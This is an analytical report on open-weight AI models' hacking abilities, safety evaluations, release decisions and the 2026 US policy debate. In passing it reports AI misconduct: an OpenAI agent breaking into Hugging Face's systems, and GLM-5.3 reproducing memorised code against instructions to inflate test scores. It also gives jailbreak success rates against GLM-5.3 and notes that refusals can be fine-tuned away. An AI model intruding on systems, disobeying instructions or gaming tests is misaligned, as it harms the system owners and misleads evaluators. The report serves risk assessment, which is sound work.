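On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for about two weeks. The model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company wanted to test it further and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai wrote in the model card that this ability "developed faster than we expected". But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had trained the model on hacking tasks, so the improvement was not a complete surprise. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai intended the model to get better at finding flaws, but not to improve so much at exploiting them.

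Selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who believed that no Chinese developer had previously publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying weights. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, so he had a commercial interest too.

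Z.ai published the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August and the full model on the evening of 28 August, after what it called two additional weeks of comprehensive safety assessment, according to IT之家. (noze dates the full weights to 25 August, but KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) also gives the 28th.)

The delay gave defenders a head start. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their developers. But two weeks is little time to fix so many flaws and get users to install the fixes.

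It is harder to tell whether the delay made the model itself safer. Z.ai described three kinds of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. People who download the weights get only the training, because the screening and monitoring are part of Z.ai's service, as is its plan to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the published model. The model card gives benchmark scores but no results from the safety assessment, so it doesn't show what Z.ai found or whether the company changed the weights in response.

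| | GPT-2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for the full model | About nine months | Two weeks |
| Main worry | Convincing fake text | Attacks on software |
| Early access | Four research institutions | Selected security partners |
| End of the delay | Depended on partners' findings and signs of misuse | Approximate date announced at the start |
| Findings made public | Credibility, misuse, detection and bias | Benchmark scores, but no safety results in the model card |
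| Similar weights from others | None at first, larger models by the end | Kimi K3, equal on a general index but weaker at hacking |

OpenAI used the delay for a study whose results could change its decision. Z.ai acted more like security researchers, who warn a program's owner about a flaw before publishing it. That is a reasonable purpose for delaying the release of a hacking tool, but Z.ai could have served it better by stating how many flaws its partners had repaired before publication.

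### Commercial reasons to publish or withhold

Safety is seldom a company's only consideration. Özcan and colleagues list several motives for publishing weights, including a belief in open science and the hope that outsiders will find problems the company missed. A company may also want to offer an ability for free so that more people buy its other products. Companies that keep their models closed can charge for every use, and competitors cannot offer the same model at a lower price.

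Meta changed course twice within a few months. iNews24's *저커버그, '폐쇄형' 오픈AI·앤트로픽 정조준* (2026) reports that Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years, but turned to closed models after Llama's performance disappointed the company. It launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without weights or a paper on its architecture, according to aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Llama's weakness explains why Meta wanted a better model, but not why it kept that model closed. Money is a likely reason, since by July Meta was offering Muse Spark 1.1 through its own API.

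On 10 August Meta published Muse Glimmer, its first open release in more than a year. The model has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer. Meta trained it on data from the closed Muse Spark models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). This let the company give away some of the closed models' abilities while still selling access to those models.

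Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the return to open weights in an essay published the same day, *The Future is for Everyone*. He rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that a few institutions must control it, and called a balance of power the foundation of safety. He also defended distillation. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, quotes him as saying that people should be able to "learn from anything you can observe". According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, he criticised US restrictions that he thought benefited foreign labs.

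These principles also suit Meta's position, since a company with fewer paying customers has less to lose by giving a model away. Chan writes that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. iNews24 interprets the change as an attempt to win customers from OpenAI and Anthropic and to compete with Chinese open-weight models.

Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but not all, use the model for free. Zuckerberg had promised to let Meta's independent board approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open mentions the safety framework but not a review by the board.

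The Chinese developer Z.ai argues that small security teams and people who maintain free software should have advanced tools for defence, not just the customers of a few closed developers. Publishing weights also advertises its models. Baptista and Chen report that its previous model, GLM-5.2, attracted developers abroad because it came close to the leading American models at a much lower price. KIberblick puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, more than most personal computers can handle, so many people attracted by the weights will pay for a hosted version. Z.ai sells subscriptions for $18 to $168 a month. Its licence also places a condition on the giant cloud companies, which are best able to undercut its prices.

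This strategy may not last. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the Chinese government might come to disapprove of it and restrict publication to protect national interests.

### One closed model with two levels of access

Anthropic offers two versions of a model that is good at hacking, without publishing its weights. Its customers can use Fable 5, which has cybersecurity safeguards, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5, which is the same model without them. Anthropic can change the safeguards, approve more organisations or remove any that break the rules. OpenAI also requires organisations to register to use its models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

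The shared model makes some test results hard to interpret. Reuters reported that Mythos 5 scored 83.8% in Z.ai's comparison, but Z.ai's table lists that score under "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". The difference matters because safeguards can lower a score on a hacking test.

Restricted access can also fail the people it is supposed to help, because in an emergency a list of vetted organisations is useful only to those already on it. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

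### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues want developers to decide how widely to share each model according to how safe they can show it to be. Their proposal amounts to four levels of access:

- Anyone may download the weights. They expect this to remain appropriate for most models.
- Only verified researchers may download them. This is for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value.
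- Researchers may experiment with the model in a closed environment, without receiving the weights.
- The public gets no access, because no form of openness would be safe.

Government AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds and develop the tests. Before publishing, a developer could present a safety case, a document that makes precise claims about the model's safety and supports them with evidence. For the second level, Özcan and colleagues point to medical collections such as the UK Biobank, which give sensitive data to approved researchers who agree to protect it.

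The scheme would give researchers much of what they need. A verified download would let them repeat Soligo and colleagues' work on a model's internal states, which an ordinary API does not. But each approved laboratory would have to guard its copy, and a single theft would make the model available to everyone. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme needs continuing funding, monitoring and staff. They also suggest that developers help people use existing open-weight models instead of always publishing stronger ones.

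Better technical protection might eventually let developers release some models at a more open level. Researchers are working on models that resist harmful fine-tuning, weights that only an authorised user can modify, and ways to erase dangerous knowledge. Özcan and colleagues consider all of these methods immature.

### When another developer publishes anyway

The main objection to restraint, which Özcan and colleagues raise themselves, is that it may achieve nothing if a competitor publishes a similar model. In 2025 Anthropic flagged potentially high risks from its closed model Opus 4 in areas such as biological and chemical weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on a combination of general tests. This example only partly supports the objection, because a model can be better at general tests and worse at biology, and Anthropic would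 probably not have published Opus 4's weights in any case. Still, the public gets a dangerous ability as soon as any one developer publishes a model that has it.

Withholding the weights of a risky model can gain time even if another company will later publish a similar one. If one company could publish in March and the next in September, the first company's refusal delays public access by six months, which defenders can use to repair software or prepare other protections. If the second company would publish in April, refusing gains only a month, and the first company loses the same goodwill and customers.

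The gap also depends on whether other developers withhold their weights too. The largest version of GPT-2 stayed out of public hands for longer because some of the teams that could have published an equivalent chose not to. Those teams were among a few research groups that could discuss the matter with one another in 2019. By 2026 the developers are competing companies in several countries, and each can cite the others' models as a reason to publish its own. OpenAI made this kind of reasoning part of its official decision on gpt-oss when it asked its second question, whether similar models already existed.

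Özcan and colleagues therefore want the national safety institutes to agree on common thresholds. An agreement among Western countries alone would not cover GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Z.ai's two-week delay was voluntary, and no common rule requires the company to delay its next model, though Wagner sees the delay as a sign that Chinese developers are becoming more sophisticated about the risks of open weights.

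## How much risk published weights add

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was good at hacking. How much risk the release added also depends on what attackers already had, which included search engines, free hacking tools, older open-weight models, and closed models with imperfect safeguards.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, compare the harm people could do with a published model to the harm they could do anyway, and call the difference marginal risk. In terms of expected harm *H*,

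marginal risk = E(*H* | weights public) − E(*H* | weights not public).

Marginal risk is the expected harm with a model's weights published minus the expected harm without them, and the second term is never zero. Suppose that 1,000 groups a year try to break into companies' computers, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If 1,200 groups try and 3% succeed after a developer publishes a capable model's weights, the expected harm rises to $36 million, so the marginal risk is $16 million a year. But defenders can use the same model to repair software. If that lowers the success rate to 1.5%, the expected harm is $18 million and the marginal risk is minus $2 million, even though 200 more groups are attacking.

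To do this calculation for a real model, researchers would have to measure:

- who the attackers are, what resources they have and how many would try;
- how often they succeed with the tools they already have;
- how much the published model raises the number of attempts or the success rate;
- how much damage each success does;
- how well existing defences work, and how quickly defenders can improve them;
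- how soon an equally capable model would become public anyway.

Published studies rarely cover all of this. Kapoor and colleagues used a similar list to check seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They point out that the studies' conclusions may still be right, but the studies don't show on their own that open models add risk.

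Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws, because in early 2024 they knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded at this with open models, and security testers had used other automated tools for years. They judged the marginal risk considerable, and the defences weak, for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Before open models, a single Telegram bot had already produced over 100,000 such images. But people can fine-tune an open image model to depict one particular person, and then anybody can use the result on a laptop or phone.

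The judgement on hacking depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Models in 2024 could do little more than help find flaws. Some current models can write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control of a computer, so the judgement needs new evidence.

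Marginal risk alone is also not enough to decide whether to publish a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues note that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### Which safeguards survive

Most safeguards on a hosted model work because the operator controls the computers it runs on.

| Safeguard | What happens once the weights are public |
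|---|---|
| Filters on questions and answers | Work only on services that choose to run them |
| Monitoring and account bans | The same; nobody can watch a private copy |
| Withdrawing or correcting the model | Does not affect copies that people already have |
| Licence terms | Still apply, but criminals can ignore them |
| Trained refusals | Come with the file, but its owner can remove them |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | Come with the file; an attacker has to fill them |

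Hosting companies can preserve some of these protections. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers work with them on monitoring. This might cover many users of the largest models, since few people own a computer that can run Kimi K3. But a well-funded attacker can rent bare machines and install the model on them.

The main protection built into published weights is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) states that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust these are. Even when nobody bypasses them, refusals do little against hacking, because an attacker and somebody testing their own software can make the same request. GLM-5.2, Z.ai's June 2026 model, refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI sent it, but none of the ten tasks that simply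 involved building an exploit.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers blame GLM-5.3's "lax safeguards" for giving malicious users significantly more hacking ability. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3. The comparison is also only partly relevant to the risk from published weights, because stricter refusals would have hindered casual users of hosted copies, but a determined attacker could have removed them from the weights.

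Safeguards on closed models also fail, but the operator can then fix them for every user at once, which the developer of a published model cannot do.

### Attempts to make safeguards last

Removing knowledge from the training data looks more promising than training a model not to share it. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments described earlier are the best evidence for this, but the fine-tuning that failed to restore the missing knowledge used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. An attacker with more text and money might restore more of it. A search tool could also supply the knowledge a filtered model lacks.

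OpenAI saw no clear effect from filtering training data in gpt-oss, while Moonshot reports one in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Hacking knowledge is probably harder to filter out than biology, because a model that can program well has already learned much of what an attacker needs. A developer who removed all of it would have a much worse product.

Another idea is modular training, which would confine the dangerous knowledge to one part of the weights. The developer could delete that part from the published file and keep it for vetted customers of its own service, without training two models. But if enough of the knowledge ends up in the rest of the weights, fine-tuning could bring it back.

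The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in summer 2026 that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. The risk from the most capable open-weight models therefore depends mostly on what they can do.

### The British study of July 2026

Outsiders have tested open-weight models most thoroughly on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test.

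The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption. A data analyst with no security training could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 would need someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

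The second was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was not among the leading models when it was released.

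AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models. For models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4-Pro at $0.28. Low prices matter for marginal risk because an attacker can make many more attempts for the same money. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but did not run the open-weight models on the developers' own services, so real costs may differ.

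The study has other limits. The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the results on short tasks because it has fewer such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

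### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also placed its hacking ability level with Opus 4.6. The gap is only months long, but *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) shows that scores rose considerably in that time. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build exploits for 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points. Two closed models from April 2026 scored higher, with 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

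The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, a few days before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven runs.

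With one success in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. That success does show that an open-weight model can take over a small, poorly defended network on its own once it has a way in. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes called their assessment preliminary and estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from this one benchmark.

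A month later GLM-5.3 closed much of that gap. Fasano and colleagues compare it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because it could build complete exploits. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that chance could easily produce. AISI had warned in July that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that closed models had made in April. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, made that jump on this test in under five months.

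Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 is a large step up, but not that it has caught up with the leaders:

- Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October and found its ability to develop attack code more than twice that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
- Irregular, a security research company, ran it through 13 simulated attacks with several stages. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model (Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes the tests). It still trailed the leading models, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds.
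- Z.ai's own results put it ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, with 84.5% on a benchmark called CyberGym, but behind both at building exploits, as Axios reported at the launch.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. In a separate test, its researchers planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, which helped it find or confirm the flaw. Remembering the code would not help it find a flaw that had always been in the program. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when the researchers forbade it. Closed models also rely on memory in such tests, so the problem affects measures of absolute ability more than comparisons between models.

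### How many months behind?

Several groups express the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one general index and has also built an index of hacking ability from about fifteen benchmarks. Barry applies the hacking index to GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and rated models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person.

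| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of the leaders | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders since January | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | Open models as a group | 5.7 |
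| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Raschka's general index, described at the start, put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind in December. All these estimates are between three and seven months, but they differ on where open-weight models are weakest. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite.

The choice of tests explains part of this. GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 81% on a public set of software problems, but they scored 42% and 78% on a software test that CAISI keeps private. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so an index built from them may understate the gap. Hacking also covers several skills. The security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's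 new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI found it far behind at building exploits, the skill that most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's hacking index measure.

Uneven progress also distorts estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview, which dates from April, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. An open-weight model that equals it in August is four months behind. A model that scores slightly lower must be compared with an earlier closed model, so it may be six or seven months behind. This probably explains much of the disagreement between Anthropic's test and Barry's index.

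A model's computing budget can matter more than the gap between open and closed models. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. The length of task that the best models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was equivalent to log₂(10.5/3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months of progress. By the same arithmetic, a lag of 5.7 months means that open models could handle tasks half as long as closed models could. However, AISI found that, on its short tasks, a budget 20 times as large did not change which models were comparable.

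A gap between closed and open models can be dated in two ways. In an example from *How far behind are open models?*, DeepSeek R1 passed a threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. That could be the gap when the closed model appeared or the gap when the open one caught up. Defenders who see a new closed model want to know how long they have until anybody can download an equally capable one, and they can only estimate that from past gaps. According to the same analysis, the first model to pass a threshold has often been lucky. Since testers usually run more closed models than open ones, this may exaggerate the closed models' lead.

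Open models may lag closed ones by more than four months, because companies keep their most advanced models out of the public comparison, as Tech Jacks Solutions notes in a summary of Epoch AI's May figures.

Marginal risk should often be measured against what attackers could already use, rather than against the best closed model. CAISI tested the American models with the safeguards around them switched off, and most attackers can't get that version. They can use older open-weight models, or a closed model if they get past its safeguards. Compared with those, GLM-5.3 may have added a good deal of risk in August 2026, even if it was half a year behind Anthropic's best model.

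### What people have done with the models

Test scores measure what a model could do for an attacker, but not whether attackers have used it. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights.

This is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but 39 days is a short time. If serious attacks happened at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none would be

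exp(−*r* × 39/365),

which falls below 5% only when *r* is above 28. The silence is therefore compatible with two serious attacks a month. That assumes investigators would recognise every one. If they could trace only one attack in ten to the model, even 280 a year would be compatible with seeing none.

Public reports of misuse may well miss most attacks that use open models. A company that hosts a closed model can read its logs, which is how Anthropic learned that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, with a few successes. It disclosed the attacks in November 2025. Nobody keeps such logs for a private copy of an open model such as GLM-5.3, so most publicly known misuse will involve closed models even if criminals prefer open ones. The attacks using Claude show that hosting a model does not prevent misuse, though it let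 Anthropic ban the accounts.

Some of the clearest harm from published weights so far comes from image models. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents in which people used these models to make sexual images of real victims. The images circulate, so investigators don't need usage logs to find them.

The record of defensive use is also uneven. The best-known example is Hugging Face, which used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate its own breach after closed models blocked its requests. It could also run the model on its own machines, without sending evidence of the attack to another company. But this is one incident, at a company whose business is hosting open models.

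By the companies' own counts, closed models have found more flaws than open-weight ones. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find over 10,000 in important software, while Z.ai credits its GLM models with 2,400. Anthropic's partners also had a head start of several months over anyone who had to wait for GLM-5.3. For a volunteer who maintains a small program and wasn't invited to use Mythos Preview, the open-weight GLM-5.3 may be the first available model that can find such flaws.

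### Biological risk

Much less is known about biology. AISI states that its hacking results are not evidence about other abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. Its graders did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed wrong answer would count as a failure of the safeguards even though it might not help anyone build a weapon.

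OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss went further, but they date from August 2025, concern a much weaker model than those of late 2026, and consist mainly of questions and computer tasks. To measure marginal risk, researchers would have to give laboratory work to comparable groups of people, some with the model and some with only the internet, and compare how far each group got. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies, both of models now more than two years old, in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding relevant information. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to carry out the work.

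The absence of attacks is even less informative about biological risk than about hacking. Suppose that publishing a model doubled the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a million people, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. This would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, but the chance of ten years without an attack would fall only from 99% to 98%.

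## The arguments over restricting open-weight models

Governments have to decide what to do about open-weight models before anyone can measure their marginal risk well. In the United States, the argument over restricting them became urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

### From Kimi K3 to the House report

US officials had considered limits on Chinese models the year before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department thought about adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to export to. The White House considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared holding back innovation stopped both plans. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus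 Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a panel of several agencies approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

Kimi K3 revived these plans because it was cheap and came close to the best American models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Officials also discussed barring US cloud companies from doing business with makers of Chinese open models, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

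On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, posted an open letter against restricting open-weight models. It had 25 signatories at first, according to Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). The copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), now lists well over 200, including OpenAI and Google, which joined late. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on 27 July.

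The administration then backed away from restrictions. On 4 August it told the leading companies about a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models before release. Open models are exempt, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). By mid-October the government had not added any Chinese developer to the Entity List over the distillation accusations (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

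The US government has instead targeted what Chinese developers need to build models. In September, three security agencies accused six Chinese developers of large-scale distillation. Since 19 November, a rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to Chinese companies, wherever the data centres are, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report warning American companies against Chinese models.

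### The case for open weights

The July letter first argues that open weights lower costs and increase competition. A start-up or university can adapt a published model without training its own or paying frontier prices for every task. Many companies can offer the same model, so they have to compete on price and service. The letter also argues that open weights give customers more control, because they can keep their data on their own machines and do not depend on a single supplier.

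On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner, even one inside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality. They stayed off for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Neither the government nor the developer could have switched off a model that customers had already downloaded.

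The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. They add that outsiders can find and fix faults in a published model, while a few closed models would be "single points of failure". They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".

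Gladstein (2026), who trains activists to use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, defends open-weight models on human rights grounds in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. A dissident who plans a protest with Claude or ChatGPT sends the plan to an American company, which may have to hand it over to a government or may lose it to a spy. Paying for such a service also usually requires a bank card, which many people under authoritarian governments do not have. A model running on the dissident's own laptop needs no account and sends no data to anyone.

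This argument is strongest for small models. Gladstein concedes that models small enough to fit on a phone are too weak to be the assistants activists need. The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*), and few dissidents have that. Webster also notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights, which is a handicap especially for Chinese dissidents. Rules that applied only to the most capable models would therefore not affect most of the tools activists use now, though that could change as smaller models improve.

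Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell University, adds arguments about research and culture in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026). He writes that a variety of models may keep everyone from drifting into "a single mode of thinking", and that an open ecosystem is more likely to produce new approaches to building models. He calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own. But he thinks both sides keep the debate shallow because the harder questions, such as who will pay for training, do not suit them.

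### Amodei's case for conditions on release

Amodei rejects a ban in his reply, published by Anthropic. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and writes that the company has never advocated banning open weights. He says that forbidding US businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, because most of them are not legitimate US businesses.

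He most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. Open weights have little to do with this fear, because the most dangerous model might be one a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army.

Published weights are more relevant to his second fear, that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, because developers can hardly monitor how the weights are used and can never withdraw them. He worries most about biology. A capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. He compares the defence effort to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines.

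He therefore wants the government to keep advanced chips out of China, to act against large-scale distillation, and to require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The government has since moved towards the first two measures, but its testing scheme is voluntary and excludes open models.

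A testing requirement could still prevent the release of some weights. If a closed model fails a test for biological weapons, its developer can add filters and stricter monitoring and try again. Those protections do not come with downloaded weights, so the developer of an equally capable open-weight model might have no way to pass. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects to frontier regulation partly because developers who keep custody of their models can comply much more easily. Amodei could answer that the rule would be harder on open models only where they are more dangerous. A commentary in Tech Policy Press takes a similar view. It calls a ban "a terrible idea" but says open models should not be exempt from rules for reducing risk.

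The two camps partly agree on testing. The AI Frontiers essay, which warns of "digital feudalism" if people can only rent the best models, accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations and a documented decision before release. The camps still disagree about who may block a release after a bad result and how strong the evidence must be. The essay would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk. Amodei does not want to presume that a model is safe or unsafe before it has been tested.

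### The House chairmen's case against relying on Chinese models

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the two chairmen, are more concerned with China than with openness. Their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), begins with the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. Another committee warned against their equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

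The chairmen see the low prices as part of a Chinese strategy. China's government has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses. The chairmen point out that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They also warn that a Chinese model may behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect.

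Their case studies are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen, including for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The models run on infrastructure in the United States. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

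These details weaken the comparison with Huawei. A phone network needs spare parts and updates from its supplier, but Airbnb's copy of Qwen will keep working whatever Beijing decides. China can only withhold later models. That would hurt a company that wants the latest models, but it could switch to another developer's, which the chairmen say can take months. The warning about hidden behaviour is harder to answer, because running a model in America does not change its weights. Without Alibaba's training data, Airbnb can't rule out that Qwen has learned to behave differently in some rare situation. The same is true of any model whose training data is secret, including American ones, although a foreign government might have more reason to plant hidden behaviour.

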